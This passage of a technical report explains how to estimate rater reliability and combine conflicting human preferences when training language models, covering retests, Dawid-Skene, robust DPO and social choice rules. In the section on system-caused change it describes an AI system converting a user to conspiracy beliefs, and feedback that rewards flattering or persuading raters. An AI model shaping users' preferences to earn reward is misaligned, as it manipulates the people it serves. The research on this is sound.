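| Tom | A | B | A | A | A | B | A | A |

Mina and Tom both choose A in six of the eight weeks, so their response stability is 75%. Each gives different answers in 12 of the 28 pairs of weeks, a flip rate of 43%. But Mina's answers differ in 28% of the pairs up to three weeks apart and 70% of the pairs further apart. Tom's differ in 50% and 30%, which shows no sign of drift. Averaging would favour A for both, which is sensible for Tom but probably wrong for Mina, who seems to have moved to B. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time as a sign of a genuine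 preference, but Mina would do badly on that test because she may have reconsidered.

Answers to one question are weak evidence, though. If someone gives six As and two Bs in random order, both Bs come last in 1 of 28 possible orders, so among 100 erratic raters like Tom, three or four would look like Mina. The developer should check whether Mina's answers to related questions changed at the same time, and fit a model to each session if there are enough answers. If answers differ more between distant sessions than between neighbouring ones, and in a consistent direction, that supports a real change.

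Errors can also last for several sessions, for example if Mina misread new instructions in week seven. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) reports simulations in which a method estimated reliability almost perfectly when errors were independent but overstated it when errors persisted.

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that short-running surveys find that attitudes and values are stable, while long-running surveys find that they change after major life transitions. A rater who reverses an answer within a week is therefore more likely to have made an error than one who reverses it after opening their own shop.

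Developers should also choose which questions to track before they see the answers, because selection can make noise look like change. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* demonstrates this with simulated people whose true preferences never change. They rate some items, choose between items they rated equally, and rate everything again. The chosen items rise relative to the rejected ones, as if choosing had changed the preference. This happens because the first ratings were equal partly by accident, and the choice and the second rating both reflect a difference that already existed.

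The developer can then ask for reasons. Mina might say she now finds the warnings preachy, which supports using her later answers. If she says that all the emails look the same to her by now, her earlier answers are safer to use. Tom may give no reason, or a different one each time. Reasons are only a guide, since people's explanations of their kidney choices did not always match what they chose.

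Finally, the developer can show Mina her conflicting answers a few days later, without marking which is more recent, and ask which she stands by. If she cannot choose, the question may be a close call for her.

### When the system caused the change

Even when someone has really changed their mind after careful thought, a developer still has to decide which answer to use. Suppose the shopkeeper spends a month with an assistant that never comments on ethics, and no longer misses the warnings. A developer who asks only at the end of the month will conclude that the assistant suits the shopkeeper, although using it may have changed what the shopkeeper wants.

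*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of this kind in an experiment with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily about topics that depended on their randomly assigned group. Before and after, they said whether they would choose AI for discussing personal issues.

| Topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
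|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT every day for a month, so neither the passage of time nor chatbot use in general explains the rise in the personal group. The groups started at different levels, but the difference remained significant after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. In the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the change was good. People may have learned that the chatbot was helpful, or they may have got used to avoiding other people.

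Without a suitable comparison group, random error can be mistaken for influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. A chatbot then tried, in five-minute conversations, to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. The ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later.

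High ratings tend to fall when people are asked again, even without persuasion, because some were high by accident (regression to the mean). For acts that people had not discussed with the persuasive chatbot, ratings that started above 5 did not change significantly straight after the conversation but had fallen two weeks later. The immediate effect therefore looks real, but some of the two-week change would probably have happened without persuasion. Teng and colleagues still conclude that the effect lasted, because the lowered ratings did not rise again.

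Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgement a system should follow if it can change people's preferences. They say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob's original self values a showing at −100, but the first showing turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third showing onwards, so the system will convert him.

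Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement the system follows | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
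| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person right now, with no planning ahead | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the person designated as correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Every version the person could become, each of which must be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

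They consider ordinary training on human feedback closest to following the views a person holds at the end of an interaction, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Using earlier answers instead doesn't always solve this problem. If a user of a therapy chatbot starts out endorsing unhealthy thoughts, a chatbot that follows those early answers will encourage the thoughts.

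Mathematics alone can't determine which rule is right because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can describe a harmful conversion or a welcome one, depending on the story attached to them. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

More recent work mostly extends this argument. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from a single user to a population and models how closely systems should follow changing values. Keswani and colleagues want systems to follow legitimate changes, such as those from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those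 from fatigue.

A developer can at least find out whether its own product caused a change. To do this, it needs to collect people's answers before they start using the product, record the date of each answer, and ask the same questions of a randomly chosen group that does not yet have access.

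## Estimating how reliable each rater is

If a dataset has no retests but several people answered the same question, an analyst can estimate how reliable each person is from how much they agree with the others. This works poorly when people disagree because of their values rather than by mistake.

### Agreement coefficients

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. But two people who answer at random will also agree some of the time, so statisticians subtract the agreement expected by chance:

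κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, both as shares. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, sets p_e to the agreement expected if each rater answered at random but kept their own proportions of each answer.

In an example from *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Meg answers 0 on 80% of the items and Owen on 60%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Their 60% agreement is only slightly better than that, and kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09.

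Krippendorff's own coefficient, alpha, counts disagreements and pools everybody's answers to work out what chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Meg and Owen disagree on 40% of the items. Two answers drawn at random from their pool of fourteen 0s and six 1s would differ 44.2% of the time, so alpha is 0.095. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing answers, and with scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers give items values from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.74 if all disagreements count equally and 0.85 if larger ones count more.

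The coefficient also depends on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes a version that treats chance as the toss of a fair coin, which would raise Meg and Owen's coefficient to 0.20.

A low coefficient doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) considers two raters who are each right 90% of the time on a task where 95% of the items belong to one category. It gives their chance-adjusted agreement as −0.053, but that figure treats 90% accuracy as if it were 90% agreement. If the raters err independently, they agree on 82% of the items and would agree on 76% by chance, so kappa is about 0.25. With evenly balanced categories, their kappa would be 0.64. A developer who rejects data below some fixed kappa may therefore be rejecting it because most of the items belong to one category.

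The coefficient also falls when raters read the question differently or hold different values. A low value doesn't show which cause is responsible or, if a rater was careless, which one. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out, two people who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Analysts most often estimate each rater's accuracy with a method from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to combine patient histories taken by several doctors when the patients' true answers are unknown. The method estimates the true answers and the doctors' error rates together.

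It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, which lists how often the rater gives each answer for each possible true answer. One of the raters in an example by Passonneau and Carpenter would look like this if the choice were between replies A and B:

| | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A is the true answer | 75% | 25% |
| B is the true answer | 40% | 60% |

This rater leans towards A, so a vote for B is stronger evidence than one from someone without that habit. If the two rows were identical, the rater's answers would carry no information.

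The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with the guesses and fill in that rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to work out how probable each possible answer is for each item.
4. Go back to step 2, now counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π_t is the share of items whose true answer is t, and C_j(t, y_j) is the entry in rater j's matrix for giving answer y_j when the truth is t, then

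P(t | answers) ∝ π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …

where the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1. Step 2 then sets C_j(t, k) to the sum of P(t) over the items on which rater j answered k, divided by the sum of P(t) over all the items that rater j answered. Statisticians call this alternation the expectation-maximisation or EM algorithm, and Dawid and Skene describe it as slow but sure.

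Suppose that three raters compare the shopkeeper's emails. Ruth is right 90% of the time, and Sam and Ines are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. Ruth picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the two possibilities have relative weights of

A: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

so the probability that A is right is 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8, although A lost the vote. Over many items, a majority vote among these three would be right 79% of the time, which is worse than listening to Ruth alone.

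Nobody knows the accuracies at the start, of course. If the raters answer 100 such comparisons in the proportions that their accuracies predict, they all agree on 34, Ruth is outvoted on 18, and Sam and Ines are each outvoted on 24. The estimates then develop as follows, in a simplified version that gives each rater a single accuracy and keeps the prior odds even:

| Pass | Ruth's estimated accuracy | Sam's and Ines's | Probability that Ruth is right when outvoted |
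|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Ruth agrees with each of the others on 58% of the items, while Sam and Ines agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent and the two answers equally common, the agreement between raters 1 and 2, A_12, depends on their accuracies a_1 and a_2:

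2A_12 − 1 = (2a_1 − 1)(2a_2 − 1)

Three raters give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies. The flip-rate formula is the special case in which both answers come from the same person. But the difference between 58% and 52% is small. With 100 items, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, so real data of that size could easily put Sam above Ruth.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that raters' errors are independent. If Ines copies all of Sam's answers, the two agree 100% of the time, and the same equations put their accuracy at 100% and Ruth's at 58%. Raters who share a misreading of the guidelines would also get inflated accuracy estimates, even without copying.

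When a question does have a right answer, the method can make data usable even if agreement coefficients are low. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 paid online raters per sentence. In most sentences it identified the word's meaning with high certainty, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly. The data cost less than half as much as conventional labelling.

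Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to answer the same question, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that feedback from a product's users often lacks this overlap. Some newer methods use a model's predictions to fill the gap. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) jointly estimates the outputs' scores and a choice precision, β, for each rater. During training, *RE-PO* (2025) calculates the probability that each recorded choice is correct, and sets each rater's reliability to the average across their choices. If the model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better and a rater with a reliability of 0.6 picks B, the probability that the rater is correct is 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4), or 39%. A rater who often contradicts the model therefore loses influence over it, even when the model is wrong.

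### Dropping raters or weighting their answers

Developers can use these estimates to remove the raters with the lowest scores, but companies differ on whether to do this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's work on InstructGPT with Anthropic's 2022 work, in which the researchers did not filter raters by agreement and banned only a few who gave very poor data. The researchers hoped that a larger and more diverse dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

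Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested whether filtering removes the right people. They needed data with spammers, people who answer without doing the task, already identified, and found only two suitable datasets. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged the safety of the same 350 items. The other was an opinion survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers. The researchers ranked people by their average kappa with the others, by CrowdTruth, which also measures agreement but allows for ambiguous items, and by MACE, a relative of the Dawid-Skene method that estimates how often each person ignores the question.

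On the opinion survey, none of these methods classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so spammers never made up more than half of the people removed. On the safety data, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters. Accuracy was best at 2% to 4%. As more people were removed, the average answers moved away from those of the genuine raters. The researchers recommend removing less than 5% of raters.

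Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. A rater who always picks the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, and can score better than a careful rater with unusual opinions. This may also matter for the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues filtered, where the choice of raters changed some verdicts.

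Weighting keeps everybody's answers but counts some for more. In the example with Ruth, the correct weight for a rater with accuracy a is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

w = ln(a / (1 − a))

Ruth's weight is 2.20, and Sam and Ines have 0.41 each, so it takes six people like Sam, all in agreement, to outvote her. A developer who had dropped everyone below 70% accuracy would have lost the evidence from Sam and Ines. A rater who is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero, and a rater below 50% has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is usually right.

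Small samples make these weights unstable. A rater who happens to match the inferred answer on all of their first ten items would get an infinite weight. Moving each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters is safer, with the largest adjustments for raters who have answered the fewest items.

### Correcting the training loss

A developer may know roughly how many of the recorded choices are wrong without knowing which ones. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how to correct for this during training. Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, L(A, B), which is large when the model favours B but the record shows that a person preferred A. If each record has the same known probability ε of being reversed, they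 replace the ordinary loss with

L_robust(A, B) = [(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose that the person really preferred A. The record shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average of the robust loss is

[(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(A, B) / (1 − 2ε)

The L(B, A) terms cancel. Since (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε, this leaves L(A, B), the loss that error-free records would have given.

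Suppose that L(A, B) is 0.2, L(B, A) is 1.7 and 10% of records are reversed. The ordinary loss then averages 0.35 and the robust loss averages 0.2. Conservative DPO, an older method, adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other as the robust loss does. It discourages confident predictions, but its loss averages 0.47, so it doesn't remove the bias.

The correction makes the loss vary more from record to record, so training needs more data. Under the paper's assumptions, it needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much as it would without errors, where ε is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as much at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

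Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews, where a model had to continue a review in a positive tone. After 1,000 training steps with 40% of the preferences reversed at random, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 out of 1 and conservative DPO scored 0.83. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean data. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the ordinary version scored 0.78, the conservative one 0.87 and the robust one 0.94, so the conservative approach does not always lower the score.

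On real preference data from Anthropic, where nobody knows the error rate, the advantage was smaller. With the Llama-2-7b model, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. The researchers tried four values of ε and used the one that worked best for robust DPO, 0.1, for both robust and conservative DPO, which gave their own method some advantage.

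A developer might want to estimate ε from retests. Chowdhury and colleagues call ε the flip rate, but it is the chance that a single record is wrong, so it corresponds to e in the retest formula, not f. Even e is probably too high, because it includes mistakes on close calls as well as the reversals that ε is meant to measure, and DPO's logistic choice model already allows for those mistakes. Repeats of easy questions give a better estimate, since close calls cause few of the flips there. If ε is too high, the correction overshoots and makes the model too confident.

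The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely on every item and for every rater. A developer can drop the assumption about raters by giving each one a separate ε, because the cancellation works record by record. The correction does not remove bias that raters share.

### Combining reliability with consensus

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine several of these ideas. They use the Dawid-Skene method with three possible answers (A, B or a tie), discard the pairs that it classifies as ties, and train on the rest. Each remaining pair gets a weight that depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree. To calculate it, they take each rater's average accuracy across the three answers, find the share of the total that stands behind each reply, and compute the entropy H of these shares, which is 0 when everyone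 agrees and 1 for an even split. The pair's weight is then

weight = ½ (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 to 0.76 over this range. A unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.5, so contested pairs still have considerable influence.

This second step can conflict with the Dawid-Skene step. If Ruth, Sam and Ines had average accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, Ruth's share would be 43%, and the formula would treat the pair as almost evenly split. The Dawid-Skene calculation gave her answer a probability of 80%. The results differ because the shares weight each rater by accuracy, while Bayes' rule weights each rater by the logarithm of the odds of being right.

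Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets: MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and a part of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 comparisons. They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They then measured how often the trained models' replies beat those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. For Llama-3 trained on MultiPref with DPO, for example, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

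The new method scored higher than ordinary training in 32 of 36 comparisons and lower in four, but the paper marks only 15 of the improvements as statistically significant. Ten of those 15 are for SimPO, which had become unstable on HelpSteer2. IPO had one significant gain in 12 comparisons. On HelpSteer2, 11 of the new method's 18 scores were still below those of the same model before any of this training, so a developer would often have done better not to train on that dataset.

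To find out which part of the method matters, the researchers removed each part in turn, though only for Llama-3 with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Full method | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Without the Dawid-Skene step | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Without the consensus weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |

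Most of the gain comes from the Dawid-Skene step, and the weights add about one point. It is less clear whether better estimates of the raters' reliability explain the gain, because the step also removed many more contested pairs. It classified 29% of MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and the number of training pairs and the training time both fell by about 19%. Huang and colleagues found that their method did better than removing the answers raters said they were unsure about, but that filter removed only 4% of the answers. A fairer test would remove an equal number of contested pairs without estimating anyone's reliability.

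The reliability scores also have problems. On MultiPref, scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had answered very few questions. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated each answer's position in the record, from one to six, as a separate rater. They acknowledge that this may add noise and that they have not tested larger models.

### When there is no single right answer

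The Dawid-Skene method assumes that each question has one right answer, which raters give more or less accurately. This is a reasonable assumption about word meanings but often a poor one about values. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters want an assistant to stay out of a shopkeeper's affairs unless somebody asks, and 20 think candour matters more. Nobody makes errors, and the two groups disagree on half of the questions, equally often in each direction. The method will treat the majority's answers as correct and estimate the minority's accuracy at 0.5, which gives the minority a weight of ln(0.5 / 0.5), or zero.

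Their answers now have zero weight, even on questions where the groups agree. If they differed on 60% of the questions, their weight would be negative, and their vote for A would count as evidence for B. Even if they differed on only 20%, their weight would be 1.39, compared with 2.20 for a majority member who makes careless mistakes on 10% of the questions.

Such a minority may be better informed than the majority. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded hate speech that only members of the targeted group recognise. It finds that in four datasets on toxic language and hate speech, raters' gender and race significantly affected their labels, and that disagreement was greater between groups further apart, such as irreligious and very religious people.

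In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested the problem by simulation. They created 150 raters, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five answers each. They then varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed. As this share rose, the Dawid-Skene method and four others remained accurate about the majority's views but became less accurate about the minority's. Their method, NUTMEG, which estimates one true answer per group for each item, recovered most of the minority's views. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

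NUTMEG assumes that everyone within a group holds the same view, so it suited the simulated groups, where this was true. With real data, the developer must also know which groups matter and who belongs to them. A rater who disagrees with most of their group will still look incompetent.

Another reply is to measure accuracy only on questions that nobody seriously disputes. A developer might include an email that gives the wrong date for the sale and see who notices. The candour-first raters would pass, while people who answer at random would not. But the developer must choose these questions in advance, because if it picks items on which all five raters agreed, some will be divisive questions that no minority member happened to see. With a 20% minority, this happens to 0.8⁵, or 33%, of divisive items. Accuracy on obvious questions also overstates how reliable people are on difficult ones,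 as the kidney experiments showed.

Retests measure a rater's reliability without comparing them with other people. Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring raters on how consistent their own answers are across time, wording and order, and using the scores to weight their answers in training. A minority member who never errs will never change an answer, and so will keep full weight however unpopular their views. But retests would also give high scores to the fixed answers that Fleisig and colleagues found among the most recognisable spammers, and low scores to people who change their minds or find many questions close.

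The table shows the three measures for four invented raters. In this example, the groups disagree on half of the questions, and A and B are right equally often on the rest.

| Rater | Match with the inferred answers | Accuracy on undisputed questions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority member who never errs | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Majority member who errs on 10% | 90% | 90% | 18% |
| Person who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
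| Person who always clicks on the left | 50% | 50% | 0%, or 100% if the replies swap places |

Undisputed questions can distinguish a rater with minority views from one who answers at random or always clicks left, which agreement with the inferred answers cannot do. Retests with the positions swapped can then distinguish random answering from always clicking left. A developer can reasonably drop a rater who fails the undisputed questions and also has a flip rate near 50%, or near 100% after a swap. The remaining raters' weights should be based on these two checks, not on agreement on disputed questions. The weights should differ only modestly, because with 20 repeats, a rater whose true flip rate is 15% could easily appear to have one of 7% or 23%, which corresponds to a weight of 3.3 or 1.9.

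Such weights keep the minority in the data, but they do not determine what the assistant should do when 80 reliable people want one thing and 20 equally reliable people want another.

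## Combining answers from people who disagree

When reliable people disagree, a developer needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision. Two reasonable rules applied to the same answers can lead the developer to choose different replies.

### One set of rankings, different winners

Suppose raters in the shopkeeper case rank three replies. Reply A contains the email and the warning, and reply B contains only the email. Reply C is an email with another false claim, that prices will never be this low again. Fifty-five per cent of the raters value candour and rank A over B over C. The other forty-five per cent rank B over C over A, because an unrequested warning bothers them more than an exaggeration.

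Majority comparison takes the replies two at a time. A beats B by 55% to 45% and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, gives a reply 2 points whenever a rater ranks it first, 1 point for second place and none for last place. The average scores are

A: 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 0 = 1.10

B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45

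C: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45

so B wins. More people prefer A, but nearly half of the raters put it last, while nobody puts B last.

Rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose 55% of people rank answer A above answer B, and the other 45% rank B above A. If the 55% would score A at 8 out of 10 and B at 7, and the 45% would score A at 1 and B at 8, then B has the higher average, by 7.45 to 4.85. If the rankings are the same but the 55% would score A at 10 and B at 2, and the 45% would score A at 5 and B at 6, then A has the higher average, by 7.75 to 3.80.

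Sometimes majority comparison has no winner at all. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

In one possible set of rankings, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. For these rankings, the Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority, picks B.

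In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules for combining people's rankings of three or more options. He required a rule to accept any set of rankings, always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options using only how people rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship, which copies one person's ranking, meets all four conditions. The Borda count fails the last one. If the developer drops reply C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B.

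Conitzer and colleagues argue that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, instead of improvising. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to improve accuracy on factual questions. The theory can't identify the best rule for combining answers, but it shows which desirable properties each one lacks.

### Standard training applies a Borda count

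*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* observes that developers combine answers in very different ways and often don't explain why. Many never explicitly choose a voting rule, but their training method applies one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a standard reward model trained on the pooled comparisons of people who disagree ranks replies by their Borda counts.

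Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate:

average of P(y over z) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Here y is the reply, z ranges over the replies it could be compared with, r is the reward model's score, and P is the share of raters who prefer y to z. The left side is the Borda count of y on a scale from 0 to 1. The right side always rises with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

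In the shopkeeper case, the best-fitting scores are 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. They imply these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two percentages add up to 110% in both columns, as the proof requires. But the logistic choice model puts A and B in the wrong order. It assumes that everyone chooses according to the same set of scores, so B's unanimous win over C also raises B's score relative to A's.

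The theorem requires that raters compare every pair equally often, that the data be unlimited, and that the reward model be free to give each reply any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Replies that appear more often count for more in the average, so the result depends on which replies the developer happened to generate.

Adding a near-copy of one reply can change which reply wins. Suppose the developer adds a reworded version of A that everyone ranks just below the original. With four replies, first place earns 3 points, and A now beats B by 2.10 to 1.90, although nobody has changed their mind. This can easily happen by accident because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide how to measure closeness.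 *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research in this area treats the options as unrelated.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before training. This step, which looks like routine data cleaning, changes the rule again and can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then ranks replies by how many majority comparisons they win. This is the Copeland rule, and it picks A.

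### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They imagine a college admissions assistant whose users say whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would prefer other content, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students badly.

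The Borda count ignores how strongly each person prefers one reply to another, because it uses only each reply's position among that person's options. A rule that maximised average benefit would take that strength into account. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rules agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't regard maximising average benefit as automatically safer, since it can give too much influence to people with extreme preferences.

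Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each reply. In the simpler version, the model gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that someone prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, the categorical one, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. In the shopkeeper case, reply A should have a wide spread, because people rank it either first or last.

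The researchers tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies explain. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data and 0.53 for one trained on both. The lower value for the combined data shows that the method detected the mixture without labels for the two kinds of judgment.

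The models then scored pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A cautious developer can judge each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores instead of their average.

| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful reply | Identifies the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
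| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since both new models did worse than the standard one when judged by their averages. Caution is also a value judgement. It suits jailbreaks, where one side of the disagreement concerns harm, but in the shopkeeper case it would favour B simply because A divides people. A wide spread doesn't show who disagrees, and it may come from careless answers, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also count as hidden context. The developer therefore still needs retests to tell disagreement from carelessness.

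### Testing a rule against axioms

Social choice theorists often judge a rule by axioms, which are properties that any acceptable result should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of these to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one reply to another, the reward model should rank it higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

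In the shopkeeper case, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. The Borda count puts B first, so it fails the second axiom. It satisfies the first, because it ranks B above C.

Ge and colleagues study linear reward models, which score each reply with a weighted sum of its numerical features. They prove that training such a model with any of the usual loss functions can violate both axioms, even if every pair appears equally often. The model can therefore rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first.

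A model trained on everyone's comparisons can give a higher score to a version that every rater likes less, because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons. Suppose the model scores emails on their clarity and how much ethical commentary they contain. Most raters like commentary but care even more about clarity, while the rest dislike commentary. Everyone would then prefer a version with slightly less commentary that is slightly clearer. But if the most influential comparisons are between emails with very different amounts of commentary, training may give commentary the larger weight, and the model will then score the less clear version higher.

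Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that counts only which reply wins each majority comparison can also violate unanimity. They propose a more complicated rule, Leximax Copeland, that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, trying the replies with the most majority wins first, and accepts a reply only if a linear model can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that a linear model could reproduce each rater's own ranking.

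The theorem describes a simplified case, because real raters are rarely unanimous and developers usually train the features along with the weights. But later work suggests that the difficulty is more general. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that more flexible polynomial models can fail in the same way. Balanced data can restore Pareto optimality, but not majority consistency.

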